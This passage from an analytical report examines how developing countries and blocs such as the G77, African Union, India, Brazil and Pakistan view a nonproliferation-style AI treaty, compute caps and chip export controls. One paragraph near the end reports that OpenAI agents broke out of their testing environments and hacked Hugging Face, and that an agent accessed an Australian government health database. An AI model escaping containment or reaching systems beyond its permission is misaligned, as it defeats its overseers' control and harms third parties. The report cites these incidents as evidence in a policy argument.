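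The G77 got less than it asked for. The Panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, without a plenary of governments. The first Dialogue ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, not an agreed framework, although 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. When the General Assembly adopted the terms of both bodies on 26 August 2025, the G77 joined the consensus but warned that nobody should mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its priorities, "first and foremost" capacity building.

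The bloc's ambitions then grew. On 13 January 2026, the G77 called for international rules that would help developing countries "establish and scale their own AI capabilities", with money and technology coming mainly from developed countries. By July it was describing the next divide as one over "the capacity to shape technology", which includes developing it. This change matters for any treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because a limit on training restricts a country that plans to build its own large models much more than one that only wants to use existing AI in its clinics.

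The G77 set out its position most fully on 8 May 2026, at a preparatory session for the Dialogue. It complained that a small number of countries and companies, "mainly from the North", control data, infrastructure and computing power, and it said developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of AI. It also said that measures restricting technology flows risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined", and that governance frameworks "should support, rather than constrain, development pathways". In a nonproliferation-style regime, the first objection would apply to export controls on chips and the second to a cap on training, though the bloc named neither.

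The phrase "mainly from the North" is convenient for the G77, which issues its statements together with China. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, told the General Assembly in September that companies in only two major countries hold most of the world's AI patents, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He presumably meant the United States and China. A country that relies on Chinese models and data centres is also dependent, and the G77 has not addressed that kind of dependence.

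A supporter of strict rules could also quote parts of the May statement. The bloc wanted countries and companies to develop AI in a "verifiable" manner, and it said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". So the G77 doesn't object to binding rules as such. But the harms it listed were bias, discrimination, surveillance and manipulation. None of the six statements takes a position on AI that helps people make weapons or on systems that nobody can control, which are the dangers behind most nonproliferation proposals. If Scher and colleagues are right about those dangers, this is a serious gap, because wider access to a technology doesn't answer the claim that it would be catastrophic in anyone's hands.

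At the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a Geneva research and policy organisation run by developing countries, used nearly the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The G77 also called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and insisted on respect for national sovereignty and policy space. Its four practical proposals concerned capacity building, finance and better use of UN bodies.

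"Policy space" means a state's freedom to choose its own development and regulatory policies. Developing countries have long used the term in trade talks, where they resist rules that would stop them from protecting young industries as richer countries once did. In AI it could cover subsidies for national models, rules that keep data at home, or a decision to regulate lightly. A treaty that decided which countries may train large models would narrow that freedom much more than a common safety standard would.

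The bloc accepted that AI should be safe, transparent and under human oversight, but said such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". Meutya Hafid, the communications minister of Indonesia, a G77 member, put it more bluntly, ending her speech with the words "capacity before compliance", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day. Taken literally, this would let a country postpone a safety rule for as long as it judged its capacity too low. The delay would matter in a country that already hosts enough chips to train a frontier model, but hardly at all in one with no large data centres.

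### The African Union

The African Union wrote its main texts on AI for its own members. In July 2024 its ministers endorsed a continental strategy for 2025 to 2030 that aims to harness AI's benefits, build capabilities, minimise risks, attract investment and encourage cooperation. In April 2025, at a summit in Kigali, 49 African countries adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence together with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development on the continent. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, cited the declaration at the Global Dialogue as part of an effort to harmonise African rules. "Fragmentation slows us down," she said, referring to the different rules in each African market, a problem African governments can solve themselves.

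The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states and deals with conflicts, has discussed AI separately since June 2024 and has asked for a common African position on AI's consequences for peace and security. An African view on limiting dangerous AI would most naturally come from the council, because the strategy and the Kigali declaration are mainly about growth.

At the Dialogue, Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, said he was presenting "a unified African position". He pointed out that Africa has 1.4 billion people but fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres. He put this down partly to "bad will" over sharing technology, and partly to a lack of finance and of African researchers. A promise of access would help with the unwillingness to share technology but would do less about the lack of finance and researchers, since a university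 without AI researchers can't do much with a supercomputer.

Menfi wanted the world to avoid repeating past errors, "when we left half of humanity outside of technology". He cited the trade in raw materials as a precedent, saying that Africans had refused to give up their natural resources and would also refuse to let others exploit their data unless Africans benefited. Jahangir and Hendrix recount that other African leaders made a similar connection at the General Assembly in September 2026. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called for more processing of minerals in Africa and an African stake in AI rules. Dunya News reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot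 be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and that the new technology should not reproduce old economic imbalances.

This comparison leads to different demands from the nuclear one. A state that feels cheated by the NPT wants an equal rule about who may hold a technology, or disarmament by those who hold it, while a state that exports cobalt and imports finished computers wants a larger share of the work and income. An AI treaty could treat all countries alike and still leave Congo in the same place in the supply chain. The minerals also give some African governments something to bargain with, which most non-nuclear states lacked in 1968.

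African governments do not all want light rules. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, warned at the Dialogue that small states must not become "mere consumers", but he also said voluntary principles are not enough. He asked for "rules that can be audited" and legal frameworks that national and supranational authorities could enforce. His proposal is closer to the IAEA's inspection work than anything the G77 has proposed. Chad's digital minister wanted cooperation that takes account of each country's means, much as poorer states have lighter obligations under climate agreements. Lesotho, which chairs the African Union's ministerial committee on communications, aligned itself with the G77 and the African Group, the continent's negotiating bloc at the UN. It said governance should build on existing regulators in each sector and recommended open models to reduce dependency.

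Lesotho's preference for existing regulators makes sense for AI in banks or clinics, where a national authority can see what is happening. Those regulators could do little about a dangerous model that a company trains on another continent. Eswatini's proposal would reach that company if its home government agreed to take part.

### India

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, has argued that AI governance has to include access. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, which he co-chaired in February 2025, he said that access mattered most for the Global South, which is short of computing power, talent, data and money. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, he proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety by design, transparency, and strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. These prohibitions would apply to everyone and cover certain uses of AI,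 not possession of it.

India hosted the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. India called its own the AI Impact Summit and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, which also included wider access to AI resources and economic development. Governments ended the summit with a voluntary declaration, which created no obligations like those in either half of the nuclear bargain.

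By September 2026 other governments had become more interested in restraint. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, supported by 22 leaders by Norway's count. It asks for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposes exploring an international institution. S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York that week. He told them that AI must not create new divides, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* (2026) reported his call for a larger role for the Global South alongside the other leaders' search for oversight.

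Jaishankar made his most specific claim in the General Assembly on 26 September, when he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deploying them for its own goals. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to choose which models to develop, without having to follow a single path. He linked this to a shift in global power, saying that "the post-1945 order is giving way to new realities". He also acknowledged that misuse of AI was sharpening bias, and that the technology had raised hopes but had become a source of anxiety.

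Jaishankar's claim resembles the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, except that Article IV makes the right conditional on the ban on weapons. The passages of his speech quoted in press reports contain no such condition. They cover making models as well as using them, so the nearest nuclear equivalent is Brazil's insistence on mastering the whole fuel cycle. A government with this view could accept safety tests, and Modi's compact suggests that India would accept bans on particular uses. But such a government could hardly accept a treaty that let other countries decide whether it may train a large model.

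It is hard to tell from a speech how firmly India would hold to this position in a negotiation. India now wants its own AI industry, so both fairness and national interest support the position, as they did India's position on the NPT in 1968. A concession that satisfied one of these concerns might not satisfy the other.

India has come closest to the nuclear comparison in a debate about nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges states to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions when they bring AI into command and control systems. India abstained, although it supports that principle. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

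Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, attributes the abstention to India's concern that the text neglected the security of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. According to Ballawar, India wants norms that everyone has helped to write, and fears ones that could codify "asymmetric obligations". Ballawar once worked with the foreign ministry's policy planning division but writes in a personal capacity. The explanation fits India's record since Trivedi's 1967 speech, but it is one commentator's account of a vote on military systems, and India could consistently take a different view of rules for civilian AI. Ballawar reports that India also warned against the "stigmatization" of technologies valuable for development, a concern that does carry over to civilian AI.

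### Brazil

Brazil's recent statements on AI retain much of Araújo Castro's case against the NPT, but they are about companies and markets at least as much as states.

President Lula told the General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was concentrating knowledge among a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries. He asked for intergovernmental governance of AI, with a seat for every state. Brazil made AI a priority when it took the chair of BRICS in 2025. Its concept note for the year opposed control of the technology by a few companies or countries, Patrick reports in *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform*.

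The BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in July 2025. Norberto Moretti, Brazil's deputy ambassador to the UN, summarised it on 25 September at the launch of the Global Dialogue. He said the leaders wanted the UN at the core of AI governance, considered digital sovereignty and the right to development "paramount", and wanted access to AI to be fair and equitable. Brazil invited all other UN members to endorse the statement. In the speech, which Brazil's foreign ministry has published, Moretti also aligned Brazil with the G77 and said regulation should avoid "new forms of structural dependency".

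In Latin America, "dependency" refers to an argument that economists there made from the 1950s onwards. They said that countries which export raw materials and import technology tend to stay behind because technology exporters get the gains from innovation. Moretti's wording puts Brazil's position close to that of the African leaders who talked about cobalt. It also implies that foreign AI companies are a source of the problem, and a treaty between governments could leave those companies' market power untouched.

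The BRICS statement is harder to interpret because its sponsors have different reasons to value sovereignty. Data Privacy Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* compares it with a declaration by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The coalition emphasized human rights, while BRICS prioritized digital sovereignty and its members' political and economic power. For Brazil, sovereignty largely means depending less on foreign suppliers, but for China and Russia it also means controlling what their citizens can read and publish. Both countries are also nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so BRICS was unlikely to object to nuclear privilege in a joint statement.

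Brazil has consistently said that governments should make AI rules at the UN. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, it argued that only the UN can provide inclusive governance directed at development, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. By this it means the UN's universal bodies more than the Security Council, whose role in AI it has had doubts about.

Eugenio Garcia, a diplomat who works on science and technology in the Brazilian foreign ministry, makes a fuller argument under his own name in *Technology for Whom and for What?* (2025). He objects to treating technology policy as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, and argues that this contest harms developing countries. Many in Africa and Southeast Asia, for example, bought affordable 5G networks from China, and close alignment with China could expose them to American sanctions or cut off their access to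 American technology.

Garcia names technology, along with climate change, as one of the two great challenges of the age, and he includes "long-term existential threats" among its risks. But he objects to the way small groups of countries try to deal with these risks. He writes that agreements among like-minded countries are unlikely to become global if they fail to consider what other countries need. Powerful states, too, may reject agreements they did not help to negotiate, he argues. This is also a problem for the G77, because a regime that suited its members but not the United States would leave out many of the companies it was supposed to govern.

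He also concedes that only a few middle-income countries could carry out comprehensive digital strategies without outside help. If he is right, the right to build national models, which Jaishankar invoked, would be useful to India and Brazil but would do little for Chad without such help. Garcia's proposals include shared facilities, such as supercomputers under multilateral control, and programmes in future institutions to promote "the peaceful uses of AI".

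### Who makes the nuclear comparison

Two speakers explicitly compared AI with nuclear technology at the opening of the Global Dialogue, and neither represented a developing country. Guterres compared AI with nuclear energy, and did so again at the Security Council in November. Annalena Baerbock, the former German foreign minister who was then president of the General Assembly, contrasted the speed of AI with the splitting of the atom, which she said "was purposefully slowed because of the profound dangers of nuclear weapons". Indian and Brazilian diplomats of the 1970s saw deliberate slowing as something the nuclear suppliers had done to their countries.

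| Speaker or writer | Capacity | Nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| G77, six statements, January 2025 to July 2026 | Official | None |
| Libya, Eswatini, Lesotho, Chad and Rwanda at the Dialogue, July 2026 | Official | None |
| Moretti for Brazil, September 2025 | Official | None |
| Jaishankar for India, September 2026 | Official | None in the passages that press reports quote; the claimed right resembles Article IV |
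| Garcia, 2025 | Diplomat writing in his own name | Implied by "peaceful uses" |
| Ballawar, 2026 | Commentator | Outright: links India's abstention on military AI to its place outside the NPT |
| Guterres and Baerbock, July 2026 | UN officials | Outright, but about nuclear energy and weapons in general |

Pakistan, which like India is outside the NPT, has also implied the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation. Its foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2026 that slowing down frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

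Some terms in the official texts recall nuclear diplomacy, but they also have other uses. The G77 has asked for "technical cooperation", the IAEA's own term for its aid, and its May 2026 request for "adequate, predictable and accessible" finance resembles an old demand by developing countries at the agency. Diplomats use such phrases in negotiations on everything from health to climate. When the G77 mentioned "safeguards" in 2026, it meant protection against bias and discrimination, not the inspection of facilities. Garcia's "peaceful uses" also has a source in space law, since the UN has had a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space since 1959.

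The G77 would have good reasons not to mention the NPT even if many of its members saw the parallel. The bloc negotiates mainly on economic and development questions, and developing states usually leave disarmament to the Non-Aligned Movement. The Global Dialogue covers only civilian AI. China, which joins in the G77's statements, is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty privileges. India and Pakistan reject the treaty, while nearly all the other members have joined it and many value it, so the group would find it hard to agree on a statement about the treaty's fairness. No government has proposed a nonproliferation treaty for AI at the UN that the bloc would have to respond to.

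The silence is therefore weak evidence that developing states would accept such a treaty, and equally weak evidence that they have already rejected one. They have officially objected to concentrated control, to rules written without them and to barriers to the flow of technology. A treaty that limited who may build advanced AI would face all three objections, whether or not anybody mentioned the NPT.

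## Who would be allowed to build advanced AI

The NPT separates its two classes of state by a date. An AI treaty could create a similar division without naming any country, by requiring a licence for new training runs above a certain amount of compute. Companies that had already trained such models when the treaty came into force could keep selling access to them, and the income would pay for safety tests, lawyers and chips. Their engineers would also know how to manage a large training run. A latecomer would need a licence before its first run above the threshold, and would have neither the income nor the experience.

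Some of this lead would exist without a treaty. According to Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, which may now matter more than new algorithms. Know-how is also scarce. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Latecomers can try to overcome such a lead with money and skill, but under a licensing treaty they would also need a regulator's consent.

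### Three ways to draw the line

The most unequal design would exempt any developer that was already above the threshold. Scher and colleagues don't propose this, and a government could hardly defend it in public. It would also be hard to justify on safety grounds, because it would exempt the companies closest to building a dangerous system. But rules can have a similar effect without a formal exemption. A regulator might automatically license companies with a good safety record on large models, which only existing developers can have. Or it might regulate new training and leave existing models alone, as the Scher draft does.

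*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a cap that would apply to everyone and that regulators would enforce mainly through chips. Manufacturers would build limits into the hardware, a global registry would track chips from factory to user, and sellers would check who their customers were. The proposal draws on the NPT and the IAEA, but it gives no group of states a recognised right to hold the technology, and its purpose is a temporary halt.

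Whether a common cap treats latecomers equally depends on how it compares with existing models. If the cap is somewhat above the best of them, other developers can catch up, and then everyone stops at the same level. If it is below them, the leaders keep models that nobody else may build. The upper threshold in the Scher draft is below what DeepSeek-R1 needed, so DeepSeek could keep that model, but a newcomer using the same methods could not train one as good.

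A pause could also bind the leaders first. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did something like this by letting developing countries with low consumption delay its controls by ten years. In AI, the nearest current proposal comes from the leading companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the companies each adopt "common limits" and stop at each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

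The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss means a better model. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but has reservations about using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training, so two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

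Only companies near the limits would have to stop, so latecomers could keep going for some time. Once they came close, they would have grounds for complaint, because the milestone concerns how well a developer understands its own models, and companies with large safety teams will probably reach it sooner. Outsiders also can't easily check the measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI calculated its loss on a dataset drawn from its own code, so nobody else can repeat the test without OpenAI's help.

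Rules on how AI is used would avoid most of these difficulties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban would leave everyone free to build advanced AI, but it would not address the danger of a system escaping its developer's control, which the compute caps are meant to prevent.

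### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that today's best models each took 10²⁶ operations to train, and that a treaty requires permission for any new run of that size or larger. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, matching today's best models would take 10²⁶ ÷ 2³ operations, or 1.25 × 10²⁵.

If the threshold is still 10²⁶ operations three years from now, a latecomer could match today's best models with an eighth of that compute, without needing anyone's consent. The leaders could use the same improved methods to train, just under the threshold, a model that would take almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations today. The latecomer would therefore reach today's frontier, but not necessarily the frontier of three years from now.

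Regulators who set the threshold because they thought that capability dangerous would have to lower it eightfold, to 1.25 × 10²⁵, to keep controlling the same capability. The latecomer would then need permission just when it could afford to build the model, while the leaders would still have the models they trained before the treaty. The rule names no country or company and applies to all new training, but it would separate those who already have the capability from those who need permission to acquire it.

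Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to revise their cap in roughly this way. They suggest that an expert panel could meet regularly and adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. A team in Lagos or São Paulo that found a way to train models with less compute could then cause regulators to lower the threshold for everyone, including itself. A limit based on loss would have the same effect without any revision, because it restricts how good a model is rather than how much compute went into it.

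The assumed rate is probably too slow. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study of 231 models, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

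*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the Scher draft, gives the highest of these figures. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. A commenter on the same post on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less.

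| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 2-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho at Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10²³ |
| Ho at Epoch AI, upper end | 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| MIRI | about 60-fold | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

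The difference between these rates affects whom regulators would have to supervise. A run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two months, which makes it a project for a large company or a government. Sixteen such chips, the most that the Scher draft allows outside monitored sites, could complete a run of 10²³ operations in about five months. At the upper end of Ho's range, they would need little more than a day. To hold the permitted capability constant at the tenfold rate, regulators would have to lower the compute threshold a thousandfold in three years, and they would end up supervising universities. Fast progress therefore makes a moving threshold harsher on latecomers and harder to enforce.

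Ho warns against putting much trust in any of the numbers. Including error margins, the estimates he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and the studies largely miss gains from the later stages of training.

Latecomers might not get the full benefit, partly because some improvements save more compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, switching from an older design to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A latecomer can do this only with access to a stronger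 model.

The leaders may also be improving faster than the older studies suggest. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods can both lower loss, so this figure doesn't directly measure efficiency gains. But if much of the improvement comes from methods OpenAI keeps secret, a latecomer's costs will fall more slowly than a leader's.

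The United States and, behind it, China are clearly near a line of 10²⁶. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the top three models on Epoch's capability index in September 2026 all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 was about 25 times below such a line, though Chinese developers have since moved past that model. Among the other large developing countries, India is the most obvious candidate. In an analysis of India's AI industry, Amit Kapoor and Anandita Doda judge that the industry is not producing globally competitive frontier models at scale. They name Krutrim, Sarvam AI and BharatGPT as domestic efforts that have yet to become the default even in India.

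A country can also approach a treaty's limits on AI development by hosting foreign companies. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter more to catastrophic AI risk than most researchers assume. Foreign companies might train models in data centres there, and local developers might adapt powerful open models. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme when they wrote. A treaty would have to specify whose permission is required when an American company trains a model in an Indian data centre.

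### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Pakistan has made the most direct official objection to unequal limits. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Mohammad Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, told the meeting that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix quote him.

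Dar accepted much of the case for restraint. He said humans must stay in control of the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He also welcomed the recognition that no company or country can manage the risks alone, and that competition is driving a race nobody can win safely (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality*, 2026).

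He worried that a few would set the pace while restrictions held others back. This would deepen existing divides, he said, and a safety agenda could become a way to exclude countries from technology. Since everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he argued, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted governments to address the whole subject in forums under the UN with universal participation.

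Dar named no threshold or treaty design, but his speech contains two tests for any design: who decides, and who has to stop. Exempting existing holders would fail both. A common cap that Washington and Beijing drafted together might stop everyone equally, but most countries would have had no part in the decision. The companies' limits would mainly stop the companies, as Dar would want, but a handful of companies would set the pace. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, put the first test more generally in the General Assembly the next day. She said that AI will affect every state, so every state should have had the opportunity to shape its rules.

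The United States is currently the main obstacle to such a process. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Pakistan's conditions would make a pause harder to negotiate, but the United States, which has the most advanced developers, had already rejected international controls.

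### Why India weighs a slowdown differently

India's foreign minister has defended each country's right to develop its own models, which suggests that India would resist a cap. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say, however, that adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences are more immediate concerns for India, because it is not yet pushing the frontier.

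Figures in the Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of its Economic Survey published in January 2026, show why adoption might come first. In April 2025, high-income countries accounted for 58.4 per cent of AI use, upper-middle-income countries for 22.5 per cent and lower-middle-income countries, which include India, for 18.7 per cent, leaving less than half a per cent for the poorest countries. A cap on new frontier models would have little effect on a clinic that does not yet use existing models.

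On this view, a pause would do India little harm for the first few years, because Indian companies could keep spreading existing AI. A lasting cap would do more harm. Kapoor and Doda write that most Indians who use general-purpose language models do so through foreign platforms, and such a cap could make that dependence permanent. India also ranks 72nd of 174 countries on the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI, so it might not be able to build a frontier model soon even if it were allowed to. The freedom to build one would therefore matter to India mostly in the 2030s.

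Some Indian commentators want their government to support a slowdown. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece for the newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) criticises the September 2026 BRICS declaration for recognising AI's risks without asking for any restraint on frontier development. MK calls on India to open talks with the United States, China and other leading states on a limited agreement with outside inspection, a fixed review date, and capability thresholds that would trigger further tests or a temporary halt. MK argues that India should pair these limits with wider access and publicly funded computing, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". The phrase is very close to Araújo Castro's complaint about the NPT, although MK supports a pause.

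### What developing states might gain from limits

Supporters of limits argue that a severe accident would also harm poor countries. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Security Council that the risks of frontier AI are global and that individual countries cannot contain them. Two recent incidents provide some small-scale evidence for this. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but the second involved a model that Australia did not build and could not have regulated at the source.

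This is the best argument for developing states to accept a cap, and Dar's speech shows that at least one of them accepts its premise. It supports even a permanent cap if the danger lasts, but only if the cap also applies to the leading AI companies. An accident with a frontier model is most likely to begin at one of the companies that build them, so a treaty that exempted those companies would limit what poor countries could build while leaving them exposed to most of the danger. Bengio also listed concentration of power as one of the three main threats from AI, with misuse and loss of control. A regime that left two countries with the only advanced models could reduce the risk of misuse and loss of control while concentrating power further.

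Supporters also point out that few developing states are close to the proposed compute caps. This is true of a cap at 10²⁶ operations, and most G77 members would be giving up something they had no early prospect of doing, much as they did when they joined the NPT. But the strength of this argument depends on how long the cap lasts. If it is permanent and regulators keep lowering it, more countries will reach it as their industries grow. Those that planned ahead will object first, as India and Brazil did over nuclear technology in the 1960s.

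There may be little safety reason for a treaty to bind countries that are far from reaching the cap, but a grace period like the Montreal Protocol's could also be used by foreign companies. Abungu and colleagues raise the possibility that if the United States and China stopped their own developers, a data centre in an exempt country would become very attractive. A treaty could prevent this by applying the cap to foreign-owned projects wherever they are and giving the grace period only to domestic ones. The same possibility gives host countries some bargaining power, because developers could avoid the cap if those countries did not help enforce it.

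For developing states, the most attractive argument for a cap on the leaders is that it would narrow the gap. Suppose the leaders stopped for two years while everyone else could train models up to their level. At Ho's tenfold annual rate, the compute needed to reach that level would fall to a hundredth, if better methods spread. A country with engineers and a few thousand chips could then quickly narrow the gap in capability. The gap in income would shrink less, because the leaders would go on selling the models they had. A country without trained researchers would gain little in either capability or income.

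This argument also depends the most on the treaty's terms. A permanent cap set above the best existing models would eventually let capable latecomers catch up with the leaders, while a cap set below those models would keep latecomers permanently behind. Even a higher cap could widen the gap instead if the leaders wrote exemptions for themselves. An exemption for military work, for example, would let the two strongest states keep advancing in secret while the cap held back commercial and foreign developers. It would resemble the nuclear powers' inspection agreements, which cover only their civilian sites.

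A fixed review date, as MK proposes, would help only if the cap expired unless governments renewed it. If the cap stayed in force until governments agreed to repeal it, those in the lead could block any change by doing nothing. Given what non-nuclear states got in return for extending the NPT indefinitely in 1995, latecomers negotiating an AI treaty would have good reason to insist on an expiry date and not trade it away.

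## Control over chips and access to models

A government that wanted to enforce a cap on AI training would probably start with chips, because few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and fast memory from two South Korean companies and an American one. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei, whose chips are less powerful and harder to produce in quantity. Nearly every other developing country has to buy from one of these two supply chains.

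The United States controls the chip trade through export licences. It claims authority over chips made abroad if the maker used American software or equipment, as TSMC does. An exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, who the buyer is and what the chips are for. The bureau then decides under its policy for the destination country, which may be to presume approval, weigh each case or presume refusal. This lets one government ration chips to most of the world without a treaty, inspectors or an international agency.

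An export licence can block a chip only before delivery, since the chip keeps working once the buyer has it. Access to a hosted model is much easier to withdraw. Most people use AI by sending requests to a data centre, and the developer can stop answering them at any time. A clinic in Nairobi whose software relies on an American model could lose access overnight because of a government letter to the developer.

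### Where the computing power is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) catalogued about 500 large clusters of AI chips. In March 2025, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the catalogued computing power and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. These shares are rough because the catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and Chinese owners disclose little.

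Researchers at Oxford found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, the New York Times reported in June 2025, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations use for AI. Hosting a data centre therefore does not give a country full control over it. An American company that runs a data centre in São Paulo, for example, has to follow both Brazilian and American law.

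India has more AI chips than most developing states. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that its national AI mission had gathered over 38,000 GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI, by June 2026. A single cluster belonging to the American company xAI had about 200,000 in early 2025. If all of India's chips matched Nvidia's H100 and worked as one machine, they could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations in two months, the size of the example run in the previous section. But the mission draws on several private providers and rents the chips out to many users, so India is much further from such a run than the total suggests.

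### The three tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Its purpose was to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI projects in the United States and a few allied countries.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
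| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Israel | A basic allocation of about 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Bottom | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, Sudan, Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Presumption of refusal |

No G77 member was in the top group, but the groups did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones, since Switzerland and Poland were in the middle group. The bottom group combined America's main rivals with some of the world's poorest countries because the drafters reused an existing embargo list. Congo would have had almost no way to buy finished chips, despite its large supply of cobalt.

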